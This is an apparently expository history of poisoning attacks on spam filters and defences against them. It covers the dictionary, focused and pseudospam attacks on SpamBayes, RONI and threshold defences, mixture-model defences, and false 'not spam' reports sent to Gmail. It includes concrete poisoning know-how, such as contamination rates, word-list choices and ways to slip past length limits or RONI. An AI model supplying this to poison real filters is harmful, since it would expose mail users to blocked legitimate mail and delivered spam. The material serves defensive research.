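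NIST's version is more precise about what the attacker can do. It lists control of training data, test data, the model and its source code as separate capabilities, along with query access and limits on control of the labels. This makes clear that a test-time attack need not involve probing. Attacks in which the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples are called clean-label poisoning. The three-word attack is an example, since the filter correctly learned every attack message as spam. The taxonomy also includes backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger during training and use it again at test time. These are possible in the causative game, since the attacker chooses both A_T and A_E, but the eight classes do not distinguish them from other attacks. Attacks that extract private information also have their own category, which Huang and colleagues had already added to the Berkeley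 classification in 2011.

"Evasion" is easier to understand than "exploratory integrity attack", but it describes only getting past a classifier, so it doesn't naturally cover test-time attacks on availability. "Poisoning" now has a narrower meaning than "Bayesian poisoning" had in 2004. With either set of names, the boundary between causative and exploratory attacks remains unclear, because a disguised message that evades the filter when it arrives may also poison it a week later.

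Vassilev and colleagues trace early examples of both attacks to spam filtering. They credit Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, with some of the first work on evasion, and Nelson and colleagues with the first poisoning of a spam classifier. They also list Kearns and Li among the pioneers of evasion. This looks like a mistake, because Kearns and Li's theorem is about corrupted training data, and Barreno and colleagues place it under causative attacks.

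## Poisoning SpamBayes so that it blocks legitimate mail, 2008

In April 2008 Nelson and colleagues presented two causative availability attacks on SpamBayes. Both train the filter on spam full of ordinary words so that it blocks legitimate mail. The dictionary attack uses a whole vocabulary to block legitimate mail in general, while the focused attack targets one particular message using the words expected in it.

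Researchers already knew that poisoning could make a spam filter block legitimate mail. Stern and colleagues had measured the effect in 2004 with padding in every spam message, and Graham-Cumming had called it a type II attack in 2006 to distinguish it from attempts to get spam delivered. Nelson and colleagues showed that the attacker needs to control only about 1% of the training messages if each one is extremely long.

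Newsome, Karp and Song had suggested a similar attack in 2006, against a system that learns to recognise computer worms. They speculated that it might also work on spam filters, but did not test it on a real system. Nelson and colleagues point out that some of their assumptions do not fit SpamBayes.

### The contamination assumption

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can send messages that the victim will later use to train the filter. They call this the contamination assumption. They restrict it by letting the attacker choose the body of each message but not its headers, and by assuming that the filter always learns these messages as spam.

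The second restriction rules out some stronger attacks, but it makes the assumption easy to satisfy, because even careful labelling lets the messages into the training set. The victim could still check the training mail and remove anything suspicious. Nelson and colleagues leave this possibility aside, and Barreno argues that only the most sophisticated users could tell whether a spam message would damage the filter. That argument is fair for the focused attack, whose messages look much like other spam, but less convincing for a message that contains an entire dictionary.

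### Why the attacker adds as many words as possible

The attacker does not know exactly what legitimate mail will arrive next. Nelson and colleagues represent the attacker's knowledge as a set of probabilities p, one for each word, that the word will occur in the next legitimate message. If a is the attack message and m is the next legitimate message, the attacker looks for the a that achieves

max E[I_a(m)], with m drawn from p

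Here I_a is the SpamBayes message score after the filter has learned a as spam. The attacker wants to maximize the expected score of the legitimate message.

Two properties of SpamBayes make this problem easy. First, token scores do not interact. The filter calculates each score from the messages that contain that token, so adding a word to the attack message leaves the scores of all other words unchanged. Second, raising a token score never lowers the message score. In the formulas from the first section, a higher token score raises H and lowers S, and both changes raise the message score.

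Adding a word therefore costs the attacker nothing. If the word occurs in the next legitimate message, it helps to get that message blocked, and if it does not occur, it has no effect. How many words the attacker needs depends on what the attacker knows:

- An attacker who knows only the victim's language has to treat every word as equally likely. The best message then contains every possible token, including names, numbers and misspellings. Nobody can write such a message, but a dictionary is an approximation.
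- An attacker who knows the text of the target message can set p to 1 for its words and 0 for all others. A full vocabulary would still work, but the target's own words work just as well and make a much shorter message.

Most real attackers would have partial knowledge, such as the jargon of the victim's trade. Nelson and colleagues left it to later work to find the best attack for such cases when message length is limited.

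In the doctoral dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) slightly corrected the argument. Adding words is generally the best strategy, with two exceptions. One arises because SpamBayes uses at most 150 tokens from a message and ignores those with scores close to neutral. Raising one word's score can change which words the filter counts, so the message score does not always rise.

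The other exception occurs when spam vastly outnumbers ham. Suppose a word has occurred in one ham message and no spam, and that after a single attack message the filter has been trained on 99 spam messages for every ham message. If the attack message omits the word, the word's smoothed score is 0.16. If the attack message includes it, the raw score rises from 0 to only 0.01. But the word has now occurred in two messages, so the filter pulls its score less strongly towards 0.5, and the smoothed score is 0.10. Including the word therefore makes it look more ham-like than omitting it. The main experiments used inboxes with 50% or 75% spam, far from such an imbalance.

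### What 101 attack messages do to a word

Suppose the filter has learned 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a certain word occurs in 20 of the ham messages and none of the spam. The filter then learns 101 attack messages as spam, all containing that word. The word now occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98%, and still in 0.40% of the ham. Its score before smoothing rises from 0 to 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.0040), or 0.83.

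The same calculation for other words gives the following scores.

| Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | none (ignored) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The scores of rare words pass 0.5 first. If a word seldom occurs in spam, this happens roughly when the attack messages outnumber the ham messages that contain it. The word found in 20 ham messages passes 0.5 after 21 attack messages, and the word found in 200 passes it after 204. The score of the very common word in the last row hardly changes.

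The attack most changes the spam scores of words that the filter had never seen before. SpamBayes normally ignores such words, but after the attack it treats any that are on the attacker's list as strong evidence of spam.

Nelson notes that this creates a trade-off for the attacker, because the words that are easiest to flip are also the least likely to appear in future mail. But a legitimate message can contain several rare words, and they do not all have to flip. For example, a message whose only counted words are ten from the third row of the table and ten from the fourth has a final score of practically 0 before the attack. Afterwards, with the default smoothing, its score is about 0.83 and SpamBayes labels it unsure, even though half of its words still count as evidence of ham.

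### Results of the dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues used mail from a collection made for the 2005 TREC spam-filtering evaluation. It holds 39,399 ham messages, based on the mail of Enron employees, and 52,790 spam messages. Its creators took care not to give the spam obvious distinguishing marks when they added it. Nelson and colleagues drew an inbox of 10,000 messages from the collection, half of them spam. In each of ten rounds, they trained SpamBayes on nine-tenths of the inbox plus the attack messages and tested it on the remaining tenth, which was different each time.

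They compared three vocabularies. The first was the 98,568-word English dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell, and the second was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts. The third simulated the ideal attack by including every possible token in every attack message.

With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the enlarged set of 10,101, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of the ham. Nelson reran the tests in 2010 and added a shorter list of the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words. The misclassification rates at 1% were:

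| Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified |
|---|---:|
| Every possible token | 96% |
| 90,000 Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 Usenet words | 19% |
| 98,568 Aspell words | 18% |

The choice of words mattered more than their number. The short Usenet list did as much damage as the Aspell dictionary, which is four times its size, because people's mail contains slang, common misspellings and other words that dictionaries leave out. Only about 16,100 of the Aspell words occur in the TREC collection, compared with about 26,600 of the 90,000 Usenet words. The large gap between the Usenet lists and the ideal attack shows that much of the evidence for ham is in tokens that neither list contains.

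In 2010, Barreno and colleagues reported a further test on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again half spam and with 1% contamination, or about ten attack messages. The table shows how SpamBayes labelled the ham and how much of the spam it labelled as spam.

| Words in each attack message | Ham labelled spam | Ham labelled unsure | Ham delivered | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 0.0% | 2.5% | 97% | 80% |
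| Aspell | 12% | 23% | 66% | 98% |
| Usenet | 24% | 29% | 47% | 99% |
| Every possible token | 83% | 12% | 4.6% | 100% |

The poisoned filter catches more spam than the clean one, as the filters trained on padded Ling-spam messages did. A user who looked only at how much spam reached the inbox would think the filter had improved.

Both word lists did more damage in the smaller inbox than in the larger one. When a filter is trained on less mail, more of the words in a legitimate message are missing from the training data or appear in it only once or twice, and these words are the easiest for the attack to turn into evidence of spam. This explanation is uncertain because Nelson found little difference between training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages.

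Nelson and colleagues call the filter unusable at 1% contamination, which is a reasonable judgement, although they did not ask any users. Even an attack with the Aspell list, the weakest of the three in this test, would make the filter send about one legitimate message in eight to the spam folder and nearly one in four to the unsure folder.

### Results of the focused attack

The focused attack requires some knowledge of the message it is meant to block. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. If bids follow a common template, much of the remaining wording is easy to guess. The attacker can also add unrelated words to disguise the spam's purpose.

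The experiment targeted 20 randomly chosen ham messages and used an inbox of 5,000 other messages, half of them spam. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability and put the correctly guessed words into the attack messages, under headers copied from real spam.

When the attacker used 300 attack messages and had a 30% chance of guessing each word, SpamBayes changed its label for 12 of the 20 targets (60%). The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original inbox, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, and 5.7% of the enlarged set. Barreno repeats the 16% figure for an inbox of 10,000, where 300 messages would be 3%. In either case, the attacker used a larger share of the training mail than the 1% quoted for the dictionary attack.

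The published results for smaller attacks differ widely. The 2008 paper reports that when the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word, 100 attack messages in an inbox of 5,000 caused the target to be misclassified 32% of the time. Barreno's dissertation, completed a month later, gives nearly 100% for the same numbers of messages. Nelson's dissertation gives over 90% for 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000.

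Nelson attributes the stronger results to two changes in the method. In the later tests, the attacker knew exactly half of the target's words instead of half on average, and every target had more than 100 tokens. The first change can't explain much, because in a message of 100 words, an attacker with an even chance of guessing each word will nearly always get between 40 and 60. Leaving out short messages probably made more difference, which would mean that the later figures overstate the danger to them.

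Barreno and colleagues tested 35 targets with 1% contamination of inboxes of about 1,000 messages. The table shows what happened to the target message.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Delivered as ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

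An attacker who knows a third of the words can usually keep the message out of the inbox, but it will probably land in the unsure folder, where a careful user would find it. The attacker needs much better information to get it into the spam folder. In the contractor example, the attack fails if the customer checks the unsure folder before the deadline.

The attack can work even if the attacker guesses only some of the target's words, because it raises the scores of the guessed words far more than it lowers the scores of the others. In the example with 101 attack messages, the score of the word found in 200 ham and 5 spam messages rises from 0.0244 to 0.34 if the attack messages include the word, but falls only to 0.0239 if they omit it. Nelson and colleagues plotted the token scores of three target messages before and after an attack and found this pattern in all three.

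### How realistic the attacks are

The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack's share of the training set is much larger when measured in words. At 2% of the enlarged training set, or 204 messages, the attack with 90,000 Usenet words added about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original inbox contained. The Aspell attack added 7 times as many. By these figures, one Aspell message is more than 300 times as long as the average inbox message. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that the number of messages is more visible.

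Nelson argues that an attacker could get around a limit on the length of training messages by splitting the dictionary across more messages, with fewer words in each. The limit could also exclude more legitimate mail than the TREC collection suggests. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in that collection have more than 5,000 tokens, so a filter that refused to learn from anything longer would lose little. But Nelson notes that the collection's creators removed many attachments, so real mail may be longer.

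An attacker could get around a limit of 5,000 words per message by splitting the dictionary across messages, but this would greatly raise the contamination rate. The attacker would have to divide the Aspell dictionary into 20 parts, so giving each word the same 101 appearances would take 2,020 messages, or 17% of the enlarged training set instead of 1%. The word that occurred in 20 ham messages would score 0.78, almost as high as before. The list of 25,000 Usenet words is more practical because it needs only five parts and 505 messages, or 4.8% of the enlarged set.

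The focused attack uses messages about as long as ordinary email, so neither a length limit nor a glance at the training folder would reveal them. It is also harder to carry out, because the attacker has to know roughly what the target message will say and get the attack messages into the training set before that message arrives.

The attack's effect also depends on how the victim trains the filter. In the experiments, SpamBayes trained on every attack message, but the project recommended training only on mistakes and unsure messages. A dictionary message might still get into the training set, because it contains the filter's most ham-like words as well as its most spam-like ones. However, each attack message added to the training set makes the next one look more like spam. A filter trained as recommended would probably start classifying the attack messages as spam and stop training on them,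 perhaps long before the hundredth. Nelson and colleagues did not test this.

The spam filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird mail program uses the same vulnerable method as BogoFilter and SpamAssassin, according to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on the SpamBayes experiments. The chapter and the 2008 paper test only SpamBayes. SpamAssassin adds its learner's points to those from many hand-written rules, so poisoning the learner changes only part of the total. Barreno concedes that the overall effect on SpamAssassin may be small.

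### The reaction and possible attacks in real mail

Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the paper on 20 April 2008. He compared it with a 2004 report he wrote with Stern and Shepherd, which Nelson and colleagues do not cite. He wondered how long the messages had to be for so few of them to affect training, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. He also thought it might be worth adding one of the paper's proposed defences, which tests each message's effect on the filter before learning from it.

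Amedee Van Gasse, a subscriber, replied to Mason's post eight days later and said he already did something like this by intuition when he trained the filter by hand. No SpamBayes developer seems to have joined the discussion.

Mason had not seen spammers use the 2004 method, and they may have had little reason to try. A spammer who makes someone give up on their filter does all the work of the attack, but every other spammer who writes to that person also benefits. The focused attack avoids this problem, since a company that uses it to block a rival's bid gets all the benefit.

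Nelson's dissertation reproduces four apparent poisoning attempts that colleagues received by email between 2006 and 2010. Three consist mostly of unusual words in no sensible order, such as "commodious delouse corpsman". The fourth repeats a smaller set of common words, perhaps to avoid a SpamAssassin rule against messages with too many different words. None of the four appears to advertise anything, so they are hard to explain as ordinary padding.

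Nelson regards these messages as strong evidence that some of the mail was an attack on the recipients' filters. They could also have come from faulty spam software that sent the padding without the advertisement. The first three are only short lists of words, whereas the experiments used whole vocabularies. Nelson adds that such messages did not arrive in the numbers needed to poison a large commercial filter such as Gmail's or Hotmail's.

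## Screening poisoned mail out of the training set, 2008 to 2018

Poisoned messages do no damage until the filter learns from them, so a defender can try to remove them first. Nelson and colleagues proposed one such defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), in the 2008 paper that introduced their attacks on SpamBayes. RONI drops a training message if learning from it makes the filter measurably worse. They also tried leaving the poisoned messages in and adjusting the filter's thresholds. In 2018, researchers at Pennsylvania State University tried a third approach, which fits a separate statistical model to the attack messages and then discards that model.

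### Testing each message before learning from it

The first version of RONI drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the user's existing mail, and repeated the draw five times. For each draw it trained SpamBayes twice, with and without the candidate message, and compared how many of the 50 test messages each filter got wrong. The small training set makes the test sensitive, because adding one message to 20 can change many scores a lot, while adding one to 10,000 changes most scores very little.

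Nelson and colleagues tested this screening on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, which puts a whole vocabulary into each message. Every dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages delivered by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the test set. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4, so any cutoff between 4.4 and 6.8 separated the two groups perfectly.

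In 2010 Barreno and colleagues described a version that calculates the limit from the user's own mail:

1. Set aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages as a calibration set.
2. From the remaining mail, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages.
3. For each pair, train one filter on the training messages and another on the same messages plus the candidate. Count how many ham and how many spam quiz messages each filter gets right.
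4. Average the change in each count over the three pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every message in the calibration set, to see how much an ordinary message changes the counts.
6. Reject the candidate if either of its changes is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

On inboxes of about 1,000 messages, this version rejected every dictionary attack message, whichever of the three vocabularies the attacker used. Each attack message fell well past the limit, more than five standard deviations from the median.

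Even without an attack, RONI discarded 2.8% of the ham and 3.1% of the spam. If the effects of ordinary messages followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations on two counts would reject only about 0.3%. Either some ordinary messages have unusually large effects, or 50 calibration messages are too few to set the limit accurately. The table shows how the filter labelled new mail. The second row also describes the filter after each dictionary attack, because RONI had removed all the attack messages.

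| Training mail | Ham delivered | Ham unsure | Ham labelled spam | Spam delivered | Spam unsure | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything, no attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Only what RONI accepted | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 11% | 87% |

The filter caught more spam after training on less mail, although Barreno and colleagues had expected it to get worse. They suggest that some of the discarded messages had confused it. But it also blocked slightly more ham, so removing those messages may simply have raised the scores of both ham and spam.

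Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) made training take about a hundred times as long, although Barreno and colleagues had not optimised their program or run the tests in parallel. They also warn that RONI may reject a new kind of spam if it looks more like ham than earlier spam did. Spam padded with good words fits that description. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered from good-word attacks by training on such messages, so a filter that uses RONI may adapt more slowly to evasion.

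Later papers raise statistical objections to RONI. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) notes that it can overfit when there are few training messages relative to the number of features, which is normal for email. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) calls the method sample-inefficient and points out that it does not specify how to choose the training subsets, although the choice affects which messages it catches.

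### Why focused attacks get through

RONI can only detect harm to messages in its quiz sets. A focused attack harms only one future message, such as a rival company's bid. If no quiz message mentions the rival or its products, teaching the filter to associate their names with spam barely changes the quiz results, and the attack message passes the test.

RONI removed a larger share of the attack messages as the attacker guessed more of the target's words, from 7% when the attacker knew a tenth of the words to 25% when the attacker knew all of them. This was probably because longer word lists overlapped more with the quiz messages. The next table shows what happened to the targeted ham when attack messages made up 1% of the training mail.

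| Share of the target's words guessed | Delivered, no defence | Delivered, with RONI | Labelled spam, no defence | Labelled spam, with RONI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

When the attacker guessed every word of a target message, RONI removed about a quarter of the attack messages and protected about a fifth of the targets. The two figures are probably close because all the messages aimed at one target contain the same words, so RONI tends to reject nearly all of them or nearly none.

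A defender who can guess which messages an attacker will target could include them in the test. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tried this against StingRay, their own targeted poisoning attack. Like a focused attack, StingRay aims to change the verdict on one item and leave the rest alone, though they did not test it on a spam filter. It also estimates how much each poisoned item would harm other verdicts and avoids using the most harmful items, so it is well suited to getting past RONI.

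Ordinary RONI undid none of the attacks on a malware detector or on a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. The version that was given the targets undid 15% of the attacks on the malware detector and 40% of those on the prediction system, but it also reduced the prediction system's overall performance to about two-thirds of the original level. Suciu and colleagues explain that most of the poisoned items did little harm individually, even to the target.

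Their third system, which predicts data breaches, was a random forest. Ordinary RONI repeatedly timed out on it, and the version given the targets undid 20% of the attacks. The delay matters for tree-based spam filters because a standard random forest has to regrow its trees for every candidate message, whereas naive Bayes only has to update its word counts.

Knowing the targets is also a strong assumption, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out. In their 2025 review, Hotoğlu and colleagues describe focused attacks as a persistent challenge because of what the attacker knows.

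### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues' other defence leaves the poisoned messages in the training set and changes the filter's score thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham, but it tends to raise the scores of spam too. If spam still scores higher than ham, new thresholds could separate the two.

To find the thresholds, the defender trains SpamBayes on half of the training mail and uses it to score the other half. For any possible threshold t, let S(t) be the number of spam messages scoring below t and H(t) the number of ham messages scoring above it. Then

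g(t) = S(t) / (S(t) + H(t))

The function g rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The defender sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper threshold where g is 0.95, or uses 0.10 and 0.90 for a narrower unsure range.

In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 training messages, the filter never labelled ham as spam at any attack strength, and it labelled only a moderate share of the ham as unsure. But with just 1% contamination, it also labelled almost all the spam as unsure.

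The formula helps explain this result. Suppose the second half of the mail contains 2,500 ham and 2,500 spam messages, and the attack has pushed 100 of the ham messages above a possible upper threshold. For g to reach 0.95, 1,900 of the spam messages must score below that threshold, so the filter would label at least 76% of the spam as unsure or ham. When ham and spam scores overlap, the rule avoids false positives by setting the threshold too high to catch most spam.

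Nelson and colleagues list this as a successful defence in their conclusion, although they acknowledge that it failed to separate ham from spam adequately. It does keep legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but a spammer who poisons a filter to make people see more advertisements still succeeds, because users have to look through nearly all their spam to find the ham labelled unsure.

### Giving the attack its own model

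In *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) object that RONI needs clean mail to start from. If the attack messages are already in the first training set, the defender does not know which messages to test or which to trust. Trying every possible division into clean and poisoned mail would take far too long.

They blame the filter's vulnerability on its use of a single set of word probabilities for all spam. Any message labelled as spam changes those probabilities, however little it resembles other spam. *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) had already suggested using several sets, so that an attack would distort only one. It also argued that a filter could easily recognise dictionary messages as abnormal, even for spam, and leave them out of training.

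The 2018 defence uses two sets of word probabilities, called components. If x(w) is the number of times word w occurs in a message, the probability of the message given that it is spam is

P(x | spam) = β₁ × Π λ₁(w)^x(w) + β₂ × Π λ₂(w)^x(w)

λ₁ and λ₂ are the word probabilities for the two components, and β₁ and β₂ are the components' shares of the spam-labelled mail. The first component is meant to describe real spam and the second to describe the attack.

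The attack messages are unlabelled, so the defence has to infer which component each message came from. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each message came from each component. The second recalculates each component's word probabilities and share of the messages, weighting each message by that probability. The steps repeat until the values barely change.

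The result depends on each component's starting values. When an existing filter is retrained, the first component starts with the word frequencies in the old spam, and the second starts with those in the new batch, giving more weight to messages that the old filter classifies as ham. When a filter is trained for the first time, the first component starts with all the mail labelled spam, including any attack messages, and the second starts with the ham.

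For example, in the causative attack on the three-word filter, the attacker sent ten messages containing "meeting" and "invoice", which the filter learned as spam. During retraining, the first step assigns each of these messages to the second component with 97% probability. During training from scratch, the probability starts at 80% because the attack has already distorted the first component. The second round raises it above 90% if no original spam message contains more than one of the three words.

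Finally, the defence checks which component's messages look mostly like ham, discards that component and uses the other as its model of spam. To decide whether it needs two components at all, it compares both versions with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = ½ × (number of parameters) × log(number of messages) − log(likelihood)

Lower values of the criterion are better. A second component adds about 19,000 word probabilities, so it lowers the value only if two components describe the mail much better than one.

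Miller and colleagues tested the defence on the TREC 2005 collection, the source of the mail in the SpamBayes experiments. They trained on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages and tested on about 4,000 others. They made each attack message as long as a randomly chosen spam message and drew its words at random from the naive Bayes model of ham. A stronger attack used only the 8,645 words that were more common in ham than in spam. The experiments used up to 100,000 attack messages.

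In the retraining test, ordinary naive Bayes lost accuracy rapidly once the weaker attack exceeded about 20,000 messages, and sooner under the stronger attack. The defended filter's accuracy stayed near 0.9 throughout the weaker attack and remained high under the stronger one. BIC selected two components at every attack strength above zero. When trained from scratch, the defended filter did about as well as ordinary naive Bayes against small attacks and much better against large ones.

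An accuracy of 0.9 still means about 400 errors in the test set, and Miller and colleagues do not say how many were blocked ham. The attack also suited the defence unusually well, because its words came from the same model of ham that the defence used to initialise the second component when training from scratch. The researchers did not test a focused attack hidden in otherwise ordinary spam, which would be harder to isolate, and they left attacks that poison both ham and spam for later work.

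### Why 101 messages broke one filter and another withstood thousands

SpamBayes became unusable after 101 attack messages, or 1% of the enlarged training set. In the 2018 tests, ordinary naive Bayes lost accuracy sharply only after more than about 20,000 attack messages, which is 2.5 times the number of real spam messages and 56% of the enlarged set. The results differ mainly because the two attacks used very different messages.

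In the SpamBayes experiment, 101 messages containing the Aspell dictionary held as much text as about 35,000 ordinary ones. The attack that succeeded against SpamBayes contained more words than the one that failed against naive Bayes.

The attacks also used words in different proportions. Messages that imitate ham contain each word about as often as ham does, so they can make the spam model resemble the ham model but cannot push a word's frequency in spam above its frequency in ham. Suppose a word is r times as frequent in real spam as in ham, and a share a of the text labelled spam comes from the attack. The word's new weight is

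log[(1 − a) × r + a]

If r is below 1, this stays negative however large the attack gets. The table applies the formula to the three invented words, using the number of real spam messages from the 2018 test.

| Token | No attack | 20,000 attack messages | 100,000 attack messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| refill | +3.40 | +2.23 | +1.14 |
| meeting | −3.00 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| invoice | −1.39 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

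The good words lose most of their weight but never become evidence of spam. The filter first misclassifies legitimate messages that also contain spam-like words. A long message usually has many good words, and their combined weight can be enough to get it past the filter unless the attack is very large.

A dictionary attack can turn a word from evidence of ham into evidence of spam with far fewer messages. In the earlier example, 101 attack messages did this to a word found in 20 of 5,000 ham messages.

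The filters also score words differently. SpamBayes counts how many messages contain a word, so a message of 98,568 words adds one to the count of each word it contains, just as a ten-word message does. Miller and colleagues' filter divides a word's occurrences by the total amount of text, so a very long message dilutes its own effect. If ham and spam messages have the same average length, the word in the example makes up about 0.0014% of the ham text and, after the same 101 messages, 0.0009% of the spam text, so it would still be slight evidence of ham. But the extra text would make the real spam words about eight times rarer in the spam model, so the filter would probably let more spam through.

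The two studies also measured damage differently. Nelson and colleagues counted ham labelled unsure as misclassified and reported errors on ham alone. Miller and colleagues reported accuracy on a test set that was half spam, where misclassifying 36% of the ham would reduce accuracy by only 18 percentage points. So the 2018 result does not show that naive Bayes can safely learn from thousands of poisoned messages.

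### A mixture model without a trusted class

*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to cases where the attacker may have poisoned the ham, the spam or both. They model each class as a mixture and use BIC to choose the number of components, about 20 each for ham and spam on the TREC mail. The program then looks for components whose messages fit the other class better. It tries revising or removing each one, makes the change that lowers the BIC most, and repeats this until no change lowers it further. It then deletes the messages that have moved to the other class and trains the filter on the rest.

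Li and colleagues tested this on about 17,500 training messages from TREC 2005. In the attacks shown below, they added real ham messages labelled as spam. The filter was a support vector machine, which separates ham from spam with a weighted sum of features, as naive Bayes does, but sets the weights differently. The table compares accuracy without a defence, with the new method, and with an earlier version that needs one class to be clean. Since the defender would not know which class was clean, they applied the earlier version to each class in turn.

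| Ham messages added as spam | No defence | New method | Earlier version |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 95.2% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| 2,000 | 84.6% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| 4,000 | 79.3% | 94.1% | 68.8% |
| 6,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% | 57.0% |

With 4,000 or more messages, the earlier version did more harm than good. It started with the ham and compared it with the poisoned spam, so it deleted many clean messages. The new method caught 89% of the 6,000 attack messages and wrongly deleted 6.5% of the clean mail. Li and colleagues reported that it also deleted 789 clean messages, or about 4.5%, when there was no attack, although their table of error rates gives 1.8%. Most of these messages were hard to classify, and accuracy rose slightly without them.

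The undefended support vector machine already lost more than six percentage points with 1,000 added messages, a much smaller attack than ordinary naive Bayes withstood in 2018. The new method also worked with logistic regression and a neural network, but Li and colleagues did not test it with naive Bayes or decision trees.

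## Poisoning that lets spam through, and poisoning of decision trees, 2009 onwards

The 2008 attacks made SpamBayes block legitimate mail, and they worked even if the user correctly labelled every attack message as spam. Poisoning a naive Bayes filter so that it lets spam through usually requires wrong labels, because a spam-like word loses most of its weight only if it appears in messages labelled as ham. A spammer can also reduce the word's weight by sending unrelated spam, but Graham-Cumming found in a test that this takes an impractical number of messages.

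A spammer cannot normally label someone else's mail, but can send messages that the recipient mistakes for legitimate mail, or open accounts with a mail service that learns from its users and report spam there as legitimate.

### Pseudospam

*Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a book chapter on SpamBayes, added a third attack to the dictionary and focused attacks. Its aim is to get spam into the victim's inbox. Nelson named it the pseudospam attack in the 2010 dissertation, which reports the results. A pseudospam message has the same headers as the spam the attacker plans to send later, but its body is harmless text from a newspaper, a book or ordinary email. Since the message advertises nothing, some users may not bother to mark it as spam, and the filter then learns it as ham.

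The body of a pseudospam message does not have to contain any sales words, because the attack works through the header tokens. Suppose the filter has learned 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the spammer's headers contain tokens it has never seen, such as a new domain name. SpamBayes ignores these tokens at first. After it learns 101 pseudospam messages as ham, each token scores about 0.002. The spammer then sends an advertisement whose body contains ten sales words that each score 0.95. The advertisement's score depends on how many header tokens it shares with the pseudospam.

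| Shared header tokens | Message score | Label |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | spam |
| 10 | 0.49 | unsure |
| 20 | 0.26 | unsure |
| 30 | 0.02 | ham |

The sales words are as spam-like as before, but the headers now outweigh them. New headers work best for the spammer, because the spam score of a header token that had already appeared in 50 spam messages would fall from almost 1 to only about 0.34.

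Nelson tested the attack on inboxes of 10,000 messages from the TREC 2005 collection, half of them spam. The attack messages combined the headers of one randomly chosen spam message with the bodies of legitimate emails. Before the attack, SpamBayes labelled about 10% of the target spam as unsure or delivered it to the inbox. This rose to more than 80% when pseudospam made up 1% of the training set, and to nearly 90% with larger attacks that made up less than 10%. The size of the smaller attack is uncertain, because Nelson equates 1% with "a few hundred" messages, but 1% of this training set would be about a hundred.

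Other spammers' messages rarely had the same headers, so the attack hardly affected other mail and is difficult to notice. It would probably evade RONI, which measures harm to a sample of existing mail, although Nelson did not report testing this.

The attack depends on users mislabelling the pseudospam, which Nelson concedes is a less compelling assumption than those behind the dictionary and focused attacks. In a further test, SpamBayes learned the pseudospam as spam, but the share of ordinary spam that it labelled unsure or ham still rose to nearly 15%. Nelson found this surprising and did not explain it. It may have happened partly because the pseudospam diluted the usual sales words.

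### False "not spam" reports

A large mail service learns from millions of users, and some of its accounts may belong to spammers. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

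This is much stronger evidence of real poisoning than the odd lists of words that Nelson's colleagues received. But Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts got more spam delivered. Gmail's filter is also not a naive Bayes filter. It combines a large linear classifier, which adds up weights as naive Bayes does, with a deep learning classifier, a sender-reputation system and other methods.

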